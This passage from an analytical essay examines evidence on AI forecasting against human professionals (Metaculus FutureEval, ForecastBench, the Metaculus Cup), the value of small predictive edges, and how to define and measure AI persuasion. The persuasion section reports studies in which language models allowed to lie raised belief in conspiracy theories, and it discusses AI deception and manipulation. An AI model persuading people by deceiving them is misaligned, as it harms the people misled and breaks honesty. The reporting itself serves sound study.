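| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The first four seasons show no clear improvement, which surprised Metaculus. The intervals are so wide that the bots' true level might have been about −15 throughout. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' lead was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00001, according to Metaculus). By spring 2026, the lead had almost disappeared. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the humans did, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it about 99% as much.

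In summer 2026 the professionals led by 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.935. If the teams had been equally good, luck alone would have produced a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 93.5% of the time.

The individual rankings favour humans more. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. In summer only four did, taking the top four places, and professionals took six of the top ten. If the ten professionals and the ten best bots had been equally skilled and their luck independent, professionals would have taken all top four places only about 4% of the time. So the best humans may still be better than the best bots. The team result can hide this, because a median gives no extra weight to the best members.

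Bots also gain less from large teams than one might expect. Wilson reports that in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten. In spring the top bot scored −4.51 alone and teams of two to ten scored around −2, but larger teams did worse. A human crowd does well when its members' mistakes are independent and cancel out. Many bots probably make the same mistakes because they use the same models. In the spring survey of bot makers, all ten of the highest-placed respondents used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. Most of the 274 bots were also weaker than the best ten, so including them made the median forecast worse.

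The bots' results in spring also depended on the type of question. They led the professionals by 3.5 points on questions that ask for a number, but trailed by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions and by 5 on multiple-choice questions. Metaculus warns that these samples are small. Some bots had also gained an advantage on numerical questions by putting all their probability on whole numbers, which humans could not easily do with a mouse. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices the problem. Questions about elections and wars are usually yes-or-no or multiple-choice, so the overall average may slightly overstate the bots' skill on the events that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

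### What a scaffold adds

The strongest bots use a scaffold, a program around the language model that organises its searches, subtasks and final answer. GreeneiBot2, the winner of the spring bot tournament, runs several kinds of search at once, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question, and combines forecasts from several runs. The system from the startup Cassi AI splits a question into smaller ones and filters the news for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning before giving the final answer.

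Metaculus enters its own simple bots for comparison. Each searches the news, gives a language model about 30 lines of instructions, and combines five of its answers. The best of them finished first in early 2025, second out of 96 in the next season, 14th out of 134 that autumn, and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. The decline suggests that other developers' scaffolds were getting better, though this is probably only part of the explanation. The field also grew, and other developers could switch to newer models during a season, while Metaculus left its own bots unchanged.

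In July 2026 Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, cited a Metaculus estimate that a good scaffold was worth nine months of progress in the underlying models. Several people in the field told him this was too low. In November he estimated that standard models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind the specialised systems, and expected them to match top humans by the end of the year. These rough estimates imply that a scaffold's advantage is temporary unless its developers keep improving it. Metaculus concluded from a survey of 39 bot makers that scaffolds matter much more once everyone is using the best models.

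The spring season also produced some evidence on whether extra computation improves forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to add almost nothing. Metaculus ran eight models in two versions each, one of which reasoned for longer, and the longer-reasoning version did better in all eight pairs. For GPT-5.1, the average score against other bots rose from 4.6 to 11.3. If longer reasoning made no difference, it would win all eight comparisons only once in 256 tries, although the pairs were not fully independent because they answered the same questions. Extra computation therefore seems to help, but all these bots ranked below the professionals, so we don't know whether it would still help a system already at the human level.

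Scaffolds also let AI systems gather evidence that few human teams would have time to collect. De Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, says its bot read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board for one Metaculus Cup question and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels for another. He estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week.

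### ForecastBench

ForecastBench uses two kinds of questions. A program generates dataset questions by filling templates with figures on armed conflict, the economy, share prices and Wikipedia pages. Market questions come from the prediction sites Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket and from the RAND Forecasting Initiative. A new AI system appears on the main leaderboard 50 days after its developers submit it. It often appears sooner, after about ten days, on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions.

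In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first in a table it posted that month, and Cassi AI's system ranked highest among the AI entries. If that system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, it would trail them by at least the observed gap 41% of the time by chance. The corresponding probabilities were 16% and 15% for two xAI entries and 14% for one from Google DeepMind. All four results are consistent with either equal accuracy or a small human lead, though the xAI and DeepMind results are stronger evidence of a lead.

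AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. Dataset questions suit language models, which can quickly look up how often something has happened before. The institute was more impressed that Cassi's system had also passed the superforecasters on market questions, because these often need judgement about unusual events. Only one other entry, from an anonymous developer, had done so.

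Good Judgment objects that many market questions are really requests for data. The institute's own examples include whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The company also raises the problem of models copying market prices. Forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

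A more serious weakness is the difficulty adjustment the institute uses to compare new AI systems with superforecasters' 2024 forecasts. Suppose, to simplify, that superforecasters scored 0.10 on questions where an average forecaster would score 0.15, and an AI scored 0.09 on questions where that forecaster would score 0.14. Both beat the average forecaster by 0.05, so they tie. But if the second set was easier than the institute thought, and the average forecaster would have scored 0.13 on it, the superforecasters are ahead by 0.01.

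Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters warned of this problem and expected the design to make an early AI "win" more likely. The institute agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. That round should provide much better evidence than comparing more AI entries with the 2024 forecasts.

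### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup has new questions every week and $5,000 in prizes. Anyone can enter, though Metaculus does not let bots win prizes. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a bot from Preseen came third. According to Astral Codex Ten, forecasters on Metaculus in early July saw a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup and a 95% chance that one would win a Cup before 2030.

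On 20 August a bot called laertes led the summer Cup with 661 points. The best human, benshindel, had 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. Alexander later included the Cup among the contests in which AI equals or beats top humans, and linked to a 16 September Economist article about AI beating some of the best human forecasters.

A Cup has only about fifty questions, so its rankings depend heavily on luck. When Alexander checked the summer leaderboard in July, only two of the humans from spring's top ten were in the top ten again. Two of the bots were also there again, but another, Preseen-Chestnut, had dropped to about 40th.

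The number of humans and bots that enter also affects which side wins. If 100 humans and 10 bots of equal skill enter, a human will win about 91% of the time, so a long run of human winners in an open tournament would not show that humans are better. A single win by a bot would not show that it is the best forecaster either, because the winner of a large contest has usually been lucky. De Neufville compares the Cups to exhibition matches, which seems right.

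### What a near-tie can settle

Alexander and Wilson both described a near-tie, though their claims sound contradictory. Alexander wrote in November 2026 that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance". Less than two weeks later, Wilson announced that professionals had beaten the bots again. The professionals had the higher average in FutureEval, but their lead was too small to show that they would win a rematch. Alexander's "equal" fits the evidence, while "or beat" depends mostly on ForecastBench's market questions and the Cup. Metaculus adds that its results don't prove equality, because the matches were too short to rule out a modest lead for either side.

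More questions would help, but perhaps not quickly. If the professionals kept their spring lead of 1.25 points and scores varied as much as before, the lead would become statistically significant after about 830 questions, or more than eight seasons. A lead of 0.26 points, which is too small to matter much, would need nearly 60,000 questions if scores varied more, as they did in summer.

A more important difficulty is that even a perfect forecaster might not clearly win a FutureEval match. Suppose every question has a true chance of 70%, the bots always forecast 70%, and the humans always forecast 60%. The bots' expected lead is only about 2.2 points, and a lead that small would need about 340 questions to be statistically significant. If the humans always forecast 50%, the expected lead would be about 8 points, and 85 questions would be enough.

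A season of 99 questions could therefore show that professionals typically miss the true probability by 20 percentage points, provided the bots did not make similar mistakes. It would probably be too short to detect a typical error of 10 points. Bots with almost no avoidable error could still appear tied with the professionals for a year or more.

### The dispute over the trend

Alexander would test Narayanan and Kapoor's view by seeing whether AI forecasters level off near the best humans or go far beyond them. He expects a decisive answer by mid-2028.

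A July 2026 post in Astral Codex Ten estimated that the best AI systems scored about 31 on a Metaculus scale, compared with 36 for professional forecasters, and that AI was gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate, AI would catch up in about six months. FutureEval's spring results, published in September, suggest that the best bots were already almost level with the professionals, so the extrapolation was if anything too cautious.

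The same trend would put AI at about 42 in July 2027 and 53 in July 2028. In August Alexander put the best human team at 40 to 50, and the lowest of his three guesses at the ceiling was 56. If the scales are the same, as they seem to be, AI would be among the best human teams after one year and slightly above them after two. That would refute a limit at the level of the professionals, but the test would not show how much further AI could go, because it would still be below his lowest guess at the ceiling.

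Daniel Reeves, in AGI Friday, doubts that the trend will continue that far. His study showing that prediction markets add little to simple models was a response to similar excitement in 2007, when a Wall Street Journal article by Paul Tetlock and others called the markets crystal balls. He expects AI forecasters to disappoint in the same way. He thinks that in a game between two top teams, even a superintelligence could do little better than give the favourite about a 60% chance of winning.

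The early FutureEval seasons are evidence that this doesn't fully apply to Metaculus's questions. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals beat the ten best bots by 20 points, which they could not have done if the outcomes were mostly random. Skill made a large difference up to the professionals' level, though Reeves could still be right that it makes little difference beyond that.

FutureEval also gives a reason to distrust extrapolation in general. A line through its first four seasons would have wrongly predicted that the bots would fall further behind in 2026. Alexander's trend uses a different measure, the scores of standard language models on Metaculus, which have risen more steadily. But all those scores are below the professionals' level, so they can't show whether progress slows above it.

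Reeves's other objection is that forecasting is a poor guide to other skills, and he notes that AI was already passing the best humans at much of mathematics and programming in July 2026. If he is right, a plateau in forecasting on Alexander's test would confirm one prediction but would be weak evidence about other skills. A result in which AI went far beyond the best teams would be stronger evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, because they chose forecasting as one of the two clearest cases in which this would not happen.

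A plateau could result from irreducible error, but also from AI systems relying too heavily on human forecasts and market prices. De Neufville lists several faults in current systems, including overconfidence, mistakes in probability and trouble reading some web pages. He considers some of these easy to fix and concludes that AI forecasters are not close to their ceiling.

Metaculus reports that hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots in spring, and that the top ten scored too similarly to tell apart. This is ambiguous evidence about how much forecasting can still improve. Much larger investments might produce much better forecasters, or specialised companies may be unable to outperform hobbyists because there is little left to gain.

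### Why parity fits both views

Both views predict a period of close contests, because AI has to reach the human level whether or not it stops there. The length of that period is better evidence of which view is right, but FutureEval has had only two close seasons so far. The bots gained about one point between spring and summer, which could easily be luck (p = 0.784).

If both teams had known the true chances, they would have given the same probabilities, and every head-to-head score would have been zero. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, they often won by more. If we treat every question as yes-or-no with a true chance of about 70%, the width of the spring interval suggests that the teams' forecasts typically differed by about 9 percentage points. In summer the typical difference was about 16 points. A few large disagreements could account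 for much of this.

When two forecasts differ, at least one is wrong or omits evidence the other includes. If the true probability usually lay halfway between the two teams' forecasts, each team missed it by about 5 to 8 percentage points. Eliminating that error would raise a team's score by only about 0.5 to 1.4 points per question. The actual errors could be larger, because the teams read much of the same news and may have shared some mistakes.

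The contests therefore suggest that neither team was exactly at the limit, but they don't suggest that either was far from it. Metaculus could investigate further by checking whether the average of the two teams' existing forecasts beats both teams, as combining a bot's forecasts with market prices beat the market.

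## What a small predictive edge is worth

If AI forecasters pull ahead of the best human teams, their lead may be too small for a contest to show. Narayanan and Kapoor put no number on "meaningfully", so a practical standard is what somebody could do with the better probabilities. A predictive edge is the amount by which one party's probabilities are more accurate than a rival's or a market's. Its value depends heavily on how often that party can use it.

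### Betting on three percentage points

Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, and the true chance is 53%. The market price has an expected Brier score of 0.25. Somebody who knows the true chance would have an expected score of 0.2491, which is better by only 0.03² = 0.0009.

This bettor has to decide how much to stake. If they bet a fraction f of their wealth, a win multiplies the wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets, the logarithm of their wealth grows per bet by an average of

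g = 0.53 × ln(1 + f) + 0.47 × ln(1 − f)

Growth is fastest where a slightly larger stake neither helps nor hurts, which means

0.53 ÷ (1 + f) = 0.47 ÷ (1 − f)

Under the Kelly rule, which J. L. Kelly published in 1956, the best stake on a contract with price q and true chance p is a fraction f = (p − q) ÷ (1 − q) of the bettor's wealth. Here f = 0.06, so the bettor should stake 6% of their wealth each time.

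At a stake of 6%, g is 0.0018. After 1,000 independent bets, the median bettor will have won 530 and multiplied their wealth by e^1.8, or about six. About 18% of bettors will still have lost money through bad luck.

The Brier score accurately shows how small this edge is. For a contract near 50 cents, g is about twice the improvement in the score, and both are tiny. The large profit comes from using the edge 1,000 times and reinvesting the winnings. But the same improvement is worth more at extreme prices. If a contract costs 5 cents and the true chance is 8%, the score again improves by 0.0009, but wealth grows about four and a half times as fast per bet as it does near 50 cents.

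A contest would be unlikely to detect the edge in the 50-cent example. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) derives a formula for comparing a forecaster with a market. By that formula, a contest would need about 6,800 such questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the edge. At the pace of Metaculus's matches between bots and professionals, asking that many would take more than 20 years. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could therefore seem to hold in every contest even while somebody made a lot of money from an AI's advantage.

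### What reduces the profit

The sixfold gain assumes no trading costs, unlimited markets, independent bets and exact knowledge of the true probability. The table shows how the median result changes when each assumption fails on its own.

| Situation | Median wealth after 1,000 bets (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 6.1 |
| The exchange charges 1.75 cents per contract | 1.4 |
| Contracts win or lose together in groups of ten | 1.2 |
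| Rivals push the price up to 52 cents | 1.2 |
| The true chance is 51.5%, but the bettor still stakes 6% | 1.0 |
| The true chance is 50%, but the bettor still stakes 6% | 0.17 |

Kalshi charges the 1.75-cent fee to a trader who accepts an existing offer at 50 cents, according to *PredictionMarketBench* (2026). A trader who posts an offer and waits for somebody to accept it pays only 0.44 cents, and would still multiply their wealth by 3.7. But other traders may accept the offer mainly when news has just made it a bad deal for the trader who posted it.

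Thin markets limit profit even when the edge is large. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) analysed Kalshi's trades in the 2024 US elections. In 24 House of Representatives contests, a model based on polls scored 0.192 and Kalshi's prices scored 0.241 (lower is better). That edge is more than fifty times the one in the betting example, but traders had put less than $250,000 into all 24 contracts, so there was little to win. Customers spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the presidential contracts, but nobody could have made money there by using a poll-based model to bet against Kalshi's prices.

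The same data fit the idea that professionals make their money from small edges repeated over many trades. Traders with more than 5,000 trades were 0.2% of Kalshi's users but accounted for 79% of the volume. They earned 1.5% after fees, while every other group lost money.

A bettor has fewer chances to use an edge when several contracts depend on the same event. If ten contracts depend on one election, a bettor who stakes 6% of their wealth on each has put 60% on one result, and would almost certainly be ruined after a hundred such elections. The bettor would do better to divide the 6% among the ten, but then 1,000 contracts amount to only 100 independent bets, and the median gain is about 20%.

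The most dangerous problem is probably misjudging the chance of winning, since no real bettor knows the true figure. A bettor who believes the chance is 53% when it is 51.5% stakes twice the right amount, which cancels all the growth in their wealth. Many traders therefore stake only a quarter of what the Kelly rule recommends. In the example, staking a quarter would slightly more than double their wealth if the 53% estimate was correct, and lose them about 11% of it if the market's estimate was correct.

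*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the betting rule can matter. The study applied five rules to one AI system's past forecasts for Polymarket contracts. Equal stakes lost 10.7%. Staking more when the AI disagreed more with the price lost 55.5%, perhaps because a large disagreement with a market is often a sign of a forecaster's mistake. Rules that screened out doubtful bets and staked a quarter of the Kelly amount gained 15.9%. That gain is weak evidence, because it comes from 42 trades and the AI's forecasts were worse overall than answering 50% every time.

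Rivals with similar tools can remove an edge. If others also estimate the chance at 53%, they will buy the contract until its price is close to 53 cents. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) models this process in finance, where AI systems that learn from the same data find the same mispriced shares at the same time. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) offers some evidence that this is already happening. It estimates that the risk-adjusted returns from one class of AI trading signals fell steadily between early 2023 and early 2025. Preseen's founder likewise faces competition from similar bots on Kalshi.

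### How AI traders have done

Most published tests of AI traders have found no edge. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi. After 57 days, the models had lost between 16% and 31%. The same models lost about 1% on average on Polymarket, where they could search for markets themselves but traded for a shorter time.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested small and mid-sized models as stock traders in 91 runs over three periods of past prices. No model's choice of shares in any run earned a statistically significant profit beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles would explain. Two runs of the same model on the same data ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so a single good year is weak evidence of skill.

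In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) separated the effect of a model's reasoning from the effect of its evidence. They recorded what four search services returned for 150 open prediction-market questions, and later gave the same results to several models. All the models were less accurate than the market price. Changing the search service moved a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. Better evidence may therefore help a forecaster seeking an edge of 0.0009 more than a better model would.

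These tests used ordinary models without the specialised scaffolds of forecasting startups, so they don't refute the profits those startups report. They are also consistent with the near-tie between the best bots and professional forecasters in contests, because a forecaster can match the best humans and still fail to beat a market price that already reflects what many such people know.

Skilled human traders are also rare. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) classifies fewer than 3.5% of Polymarket accounts as skilled traders or market makers. These accounts took just over 30% of the gains, and lucky accounts took the rest. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), which studied contracts on the same event with different deadlines, estimates that 1.4 to 3.8% of regular traders had real skill at predicting when an event would happen, but almost none at predicting whether it would.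 The finding about whether events happen supports the normal-technology view, since most questions in geopolitical forecasting contests are of that kind. But it shows only that traders rarely beat the price, and the price itself may be some way from the limit of forecasting accuracy.

### When a better forecast changes a decision

Outside markets, a more accurate probability is worth something only if it changes what somebody does. Suppose a shipping company has to choose between a strait where militants might attack its ship and a detour that costs $1 million. An attack would cost $10 million, so the detour is worth taking if the chance of an attack is above 10%.

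If the company's forecast is 30%, the ship takes the detour. A better forecaster might divide such voyages into halves with chances of 27% and 33%. This improves the Brier score by 0.0009, as in the betting example, but the ship takes the detour in both cases, so the company gains nothing.

Now suppose the forecast is 9%, so the company sends the ship through the strait, and a better forecaster can divide these voyages into two equal groups, one at 6% and the other at 12%. At 12%, the company pays $1 million for the detour instead of accepting an expected loss of $1.2 million. This saves $200,000 on half the voyages, which averages $100,000 per voyage, or $100 million over 1,000 voyages. The improvement in accuracy is no larger than the one that was worth nothing when the forecast was 30%.

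When a decision can be adjusted by degrees, like the size of a bettor's stake or a shop's order, almost any improvement in the forecast has some value. That value is usually small when the decision is already near the best choice, and it grows roughly with the square of the improvement. Doubling the bettor's edge from 3 to 6 points makes wealth grow about four times as fast.

Wars and elections repeat much less often than voyages or bets. If better forecasts raised a general's chance of winning each battle from 50% to 53%, the general would win an average of 5.3 battles out of ten instead of 5, a difference hardly anyone would notice. A bettor can also limit each stake to 6% of their wealth, but a country at war often can't limit its risk this way, and one lost battle may end the series.

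Those who expect small advantages to accumulate can answer that wars and elections consist of many smaller decisions. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* points out that every policy proposal is a prediction about the future. A foreign ministry makes proposals every day, so it could use a slight edge thousands of times a year. Scott Alexander expects something similar in business and politics. In Astral Codex Ten, he imagines firms asking AI forecasters how much a new product will earn, and political consultants asking how each advertisement will affect a candidate's chances.

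Others think resources and action matter more than foresight. Harford cites the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who argues that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to force them to be there. A state that can blockade a port has less need to predict which ships will arrive.

People and machines can also waste a good forecast by acting on it badly. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that traded cryptocurrency for their users. In 43% of positions, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within a day, but the agents closed almost half of those positions at a loss. A simple automatic rule for when to sell would have earned more.

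Decision-makers may not trust a forecast enough to use it. Alexander notes that governments already pursue policies that hardly any honest expert supports, and he doubts that they would listen to one more expert just because it is an AI. He gives himself as another example. He asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, a cause in which his own movement is investing heavily, and they put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. He decided that such systems are not good at this kind of question and kept his hopes for a treaty.

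Both arguments seem partly right. Small edges do accumulate for an organisation that makes many similar decisions, can survive getting some of them wrong and acts on its forecasts. Trading firms, insurers and shipping companies come closest to meeting these conditions. A government in a crisis is much further from meeting them, and the fear that AI could turn foresight into power is mostly about such crises.

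### Speed, price and volume

An AI forecaster can be valuable without being more accurate than the best humans. According to Alexander, a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while FutureSearch's AI costs $8 and takes five minutes. A forecast that would improve a decision by $500 on average is worth buying at $8 but not at $5,000. Most decisions in a company or a ministry are probably too small to justify a human team, so cheap forecasts could affect far more of them than forecasts do today.

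The low price also means a ministry could ask 1,000 questions for $8,000, and ask them all again a month later to see what had changed. At $5,000 per question, the same list would cost $5 million each time.

Speed matters most where others are reacting to the same news. Wang's study of trading agents includes a simple rule that buys a company's shares after good news about it and sells after bad news. For headlines that appeared after the market closed, a trader following the rule would have earned about 1% per trade with access to them before the close, but lost slightly by waiting until the market opened the next morning.

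The low price and speed of AI forecasts support Second Thoughts' point that AI could have large effects even if it only matches human quality. They also make it less likely that equal accuracy means equal power, at least if one side has a thousand AI forecasters and the other has a few human teams. If both sides can buy the same forecasts for $8, most of the advantage disappears.

Harford argues that forecasting is often valuable because experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together. An official who just reads the probability from a cheap forecast misses this, and may be less prepared if the unlikely outcome happens.

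### Forecasts about one's own choices

Skill in tournaments may not carry over to strategy, partly because most tournaments ask yes-or-no questions, while a planner often needs to know how bad things could get. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had about 30 models forecast full ranges of outcomes in cases where fast growth might suddenly stop, such as epidemics and housing bubbles. The more capable models tended to give worse ranges when forecasting far ahead, because they extended the growth too confidently. In a strategy game where the models also answered yes-or-no questions, the more capable ones did better on those questions. One model's reasoning included the possibility that a currency reform would end Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s, but its forecast still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

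A larger difficulty is that strategists need to know what will happen if they act. The two AI forecasts for a treaty are an example. Alexander's movement can't decide whether to keep spending money from a 1% chance alone, because the decision depends on how much the spending raises that chance.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of forecast. An ordinary forecast gives the probability of an outcome Y, P(Y). A conditional forecast gives the probability of Y in cases where X happens, P(Y | X). A causal forecast gives the probability of Y if someone makes X happen, P(Y | do(X)).

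Conditional and causal forecasts can differ greatly. Suppose that two countries are close to war in 10% of cases, and that the UN sends peacekeepers to 80% of these tense cases but only 5% of calm ones. Peacekeepers reduce the chance of war from 50% to 30% in tense cases and from 2% to 1% in calm ones. War then follows in about 20% of the cases with peacekeepers and 3% of those without. These conditional forecasts are accurate, but a minister who read them as advice would conclude that peacekeepers cause wars. The causal forecasts put the overall chance of war at 3.9% if the UN always sends peacekeepers and 6.8% if it never does.

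Real AI forecasts show the same problem. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5 for the probability of an AI disaster causing more than $1 billion in damage. The model's forecast was 62% if the US passed a law by the end of 2026 pausing the training of advanced AI, and 8% if it did not. The model's reason for the higher figure was that Congress was unlikely to pass such a law so quickly unless something terrible had already happened, not that a pause would cause disasters.

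Alexander reports that researchers he spoke to see a possible solution in combining many conditional forecasts. In the peacekeeping example, asking about tense and calm cases separately is enough. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but feasible for an AI. The method still fails if the forecaster leaves out an important factor. FutureSearch instead tells its AI to imagine advising the person who is about to decide. It says this works if one person decides, supplies the context, acts soon and can't easily reverse the choice. Grants to charities often meet these conditions, but foreign policy decisions rarely do. FutureSearch sells the service and offers no controlled test of it.

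The limited evidence on how well AI handles conditional questions is mostly discouraging. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about late 2025 that the models of the time did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand them. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and the institute was preparing a better test.

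Causal forecasts are harder to check, since history happens only once. The institute's researchers got around this with Freeciv, a computer game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee and colleagues save a game at turn 60, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and let the game continue. In a pilot with two such changes, all nine models did better when they took the change into account than if they had kept their original forecasts. Even so, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.169 on unchanged games and 0.360 after a change of government, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

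*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger test with the same game and newer models. Most of the eleven models predicted the direction of a change's effect better than chance. But in the main test, all eleven predicted the size of the effect less accurately than a forecast of no effect would have. They overreacted, changing their forecasts about as much after trivial edits to the game as after important ones.

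The researchers also had four models advise an AI player. Kimi K3 was the best at ordinary forecasts, but its advice seemed to make the player's results slightly worse, while advice from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol improved them. In one game, the player treated a possible loss as certain. Opus identified the mistake, and its advice on where to put a defender saved two cities. In another, Sol recommended higher taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came, which slowed the player's research. Four advisers are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the idea that good advice requires more than good ordinary forecasts.

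Chance doesn't explain most of the models' difficulty with causal questions. Unaided, GPT-5.6 Sol had one of the worst scores on the size of effects. When Li and colleagues gave it tools and a manual containing the game's rules and regularities from 447 other games, it scored better than any unaided model, but nobody has such a manual for world politics.

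## What superhuman persuasion means and why it is hard to measure

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, quotes the remark to show that even industry leaders share the worry. Narayanan and Kapoor predict nearly the opposite, at least for persuading people to act against their own interest. Persuasion has no equivalent of the Brier score that could settle the dispute, and researchers disagree about what counts as persuasion and which humans an AI would have to beat.

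### Persuasion and its neighbours

Persuasion roughly means changing what people believe or feel about their options, whereas payment and coercion change the options themselves. A salesman is persuading when he points out that a car uses little fuel, but paying when he takes $2,000 off the price.

Manipulation is harder to separate from persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, says that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving them. But a chatbot could give somebody thirty true facts in ten minutes and leave out the ten best facts on the other side. The listener could check all thirty, though hardly anybody would. This case is realistic because Simon reports that models persuade better when they pack more facts into their answers. Such one-sided selection probably has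 to count as persuasion, because lawyers and campaigners do the same.

Deception usually implies an intention to mislead, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have intentions. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes a definition that avoids this question by counting any output as deceptive if it is false or leads people to believe something false. This definition treats a chatbot that unknowingly repeats an error from its training data the same as a person who lies deliberately. It is acceptable for measuring the effect on listeners, but it can't show whether an AI is deliberately working against them.

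Any persuasion score also depends on whether the test lets the AI lie. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, but telling a model to give only accurate information made it far worse at raising belief.

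An experiment on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, shows how hard it is to decide whether payment and coercion count as persuasion. *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, a LessWrong post by the writer of Manifold's newsletter, describes a market on whether users could persuade the writer to settle it as "yes". The writer promised to try very hard to settle it as "no". Users offered cat pictures and threatened bad ratings, and one threatened to cut off his own toes. The writer gave in after users donated about $4,000 to charity.

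The threat about the toes was coercion because it attached a bad consequence to one of the writer's options, but it could work only on somebody who cared about the man's toes. The donations look like payment, although the money went to charity and the writer thought donors might have given half of it anyway. A commenter objected that the experiment had mostly revealed the writer's price. The writer acknowledged that if a researcher gives an AI $10,000 for bribes, any persuasion may be due to the money rather than the AI. One solution is to compare costs. The writer thought that an AI getting the same result with $30 of computing and a piece of string would be some evidence of superhuman persuasion.

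### Narrow and broad senses

Most experiments use a narrow sense of persuasion, in which an AI talks with somebody for a few minutes and researchers measure how much that person's stated view has changed. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch 2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, defines persuasion much more broadly, as any attempt to shift people's beliefs, preferences, emotions, attention or identity to get them to do something. This definition includes deception, building relationships, hijacking attention, mass persuasion and the discovery of new religions.

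Linch ranks persuasive ability in four levels. The first is the median human, and the second is the median professional at their own trade, such as a salesperson making a sale. The third is the human peak, such as Henry Kissinger in diplomacy or Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion. The fourth is superhuman persuasion, which has to be meaningfully better than the human peak in several important respects.

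In October 2026, Linch's best guess was that AI ranked between the median human and the median professional at persuasion. Experiments alone would suggest a higher rank, but Linch gave more weight to how little effect AI persuasion seems to have had outside them. Linch was moderately uncertain about this overall impression, which no single study could confirm. The estimate also averages very different skills. An AI could beat champion debaters in a ten-minute text chat and still be worse than an ordinary organiser at building a movement.

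*Levels of superpersuasion*, a post with a rival ranking, goes much higher. It places "hypnotic" persuasion above the charismatic leader, and above that an AI that could make people do anything their bodies are capable of. The post considers it unlikely that AI will get further than matching history's most persuasive people in a great many tailored conversations at once. An AI that matched them at that scale would be superhuman in its total effect even if none of its conversations was more persuasive than a gifted human's.

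Doubting that AI could reach the top of this ranking does little to support the normal-technology view. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom the post quotes, is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself. He is surely right, but an AI would need far less persuasive power to disprove Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. It would only have to be clearly better than trained humans at talking people out of their money.

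### Whose interest, and who judges it

Narayanan and Kapoor call the self-interest part of their prediction critical. They don't say who decides what a person's interest is.

If the test is what people judge to be good for them when they act, the clause means very little, because victims of an investment fraud believe they are making a good investment. Asking what they would have agreed to beforehand is a better test, but people also change their minds for good reasons, as a patient may when a doctor explains an operation they had refused.

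The best judge of whether persuasion harmed someone is probably that person, later, once they know the facts. But this fails when the persuasion is most complete, because a cult member who gave away a house may never regret it. An outside observer could count the house as a loss, but would then have to count a nun's vow of poverty as one too. A practical test should therefore count only losses that almost everyone recognises, such as money, health or liberty, and exclude those that people knowingly accept for the sake of something else.

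| What the AI gets somebody to do | Does it test the prediction? |
|---|---|
| Report a new opinion about a tax | No, because it costs nothing |
| Give part of a small bonus to charity | Barely, because people often do this unasked |
| Pick a wrong answer in a quiz that pays for right ones | Yes, but for small stakes |
| Buy an overpriced insurance policy | Yes, if they regret it once they see other prices |
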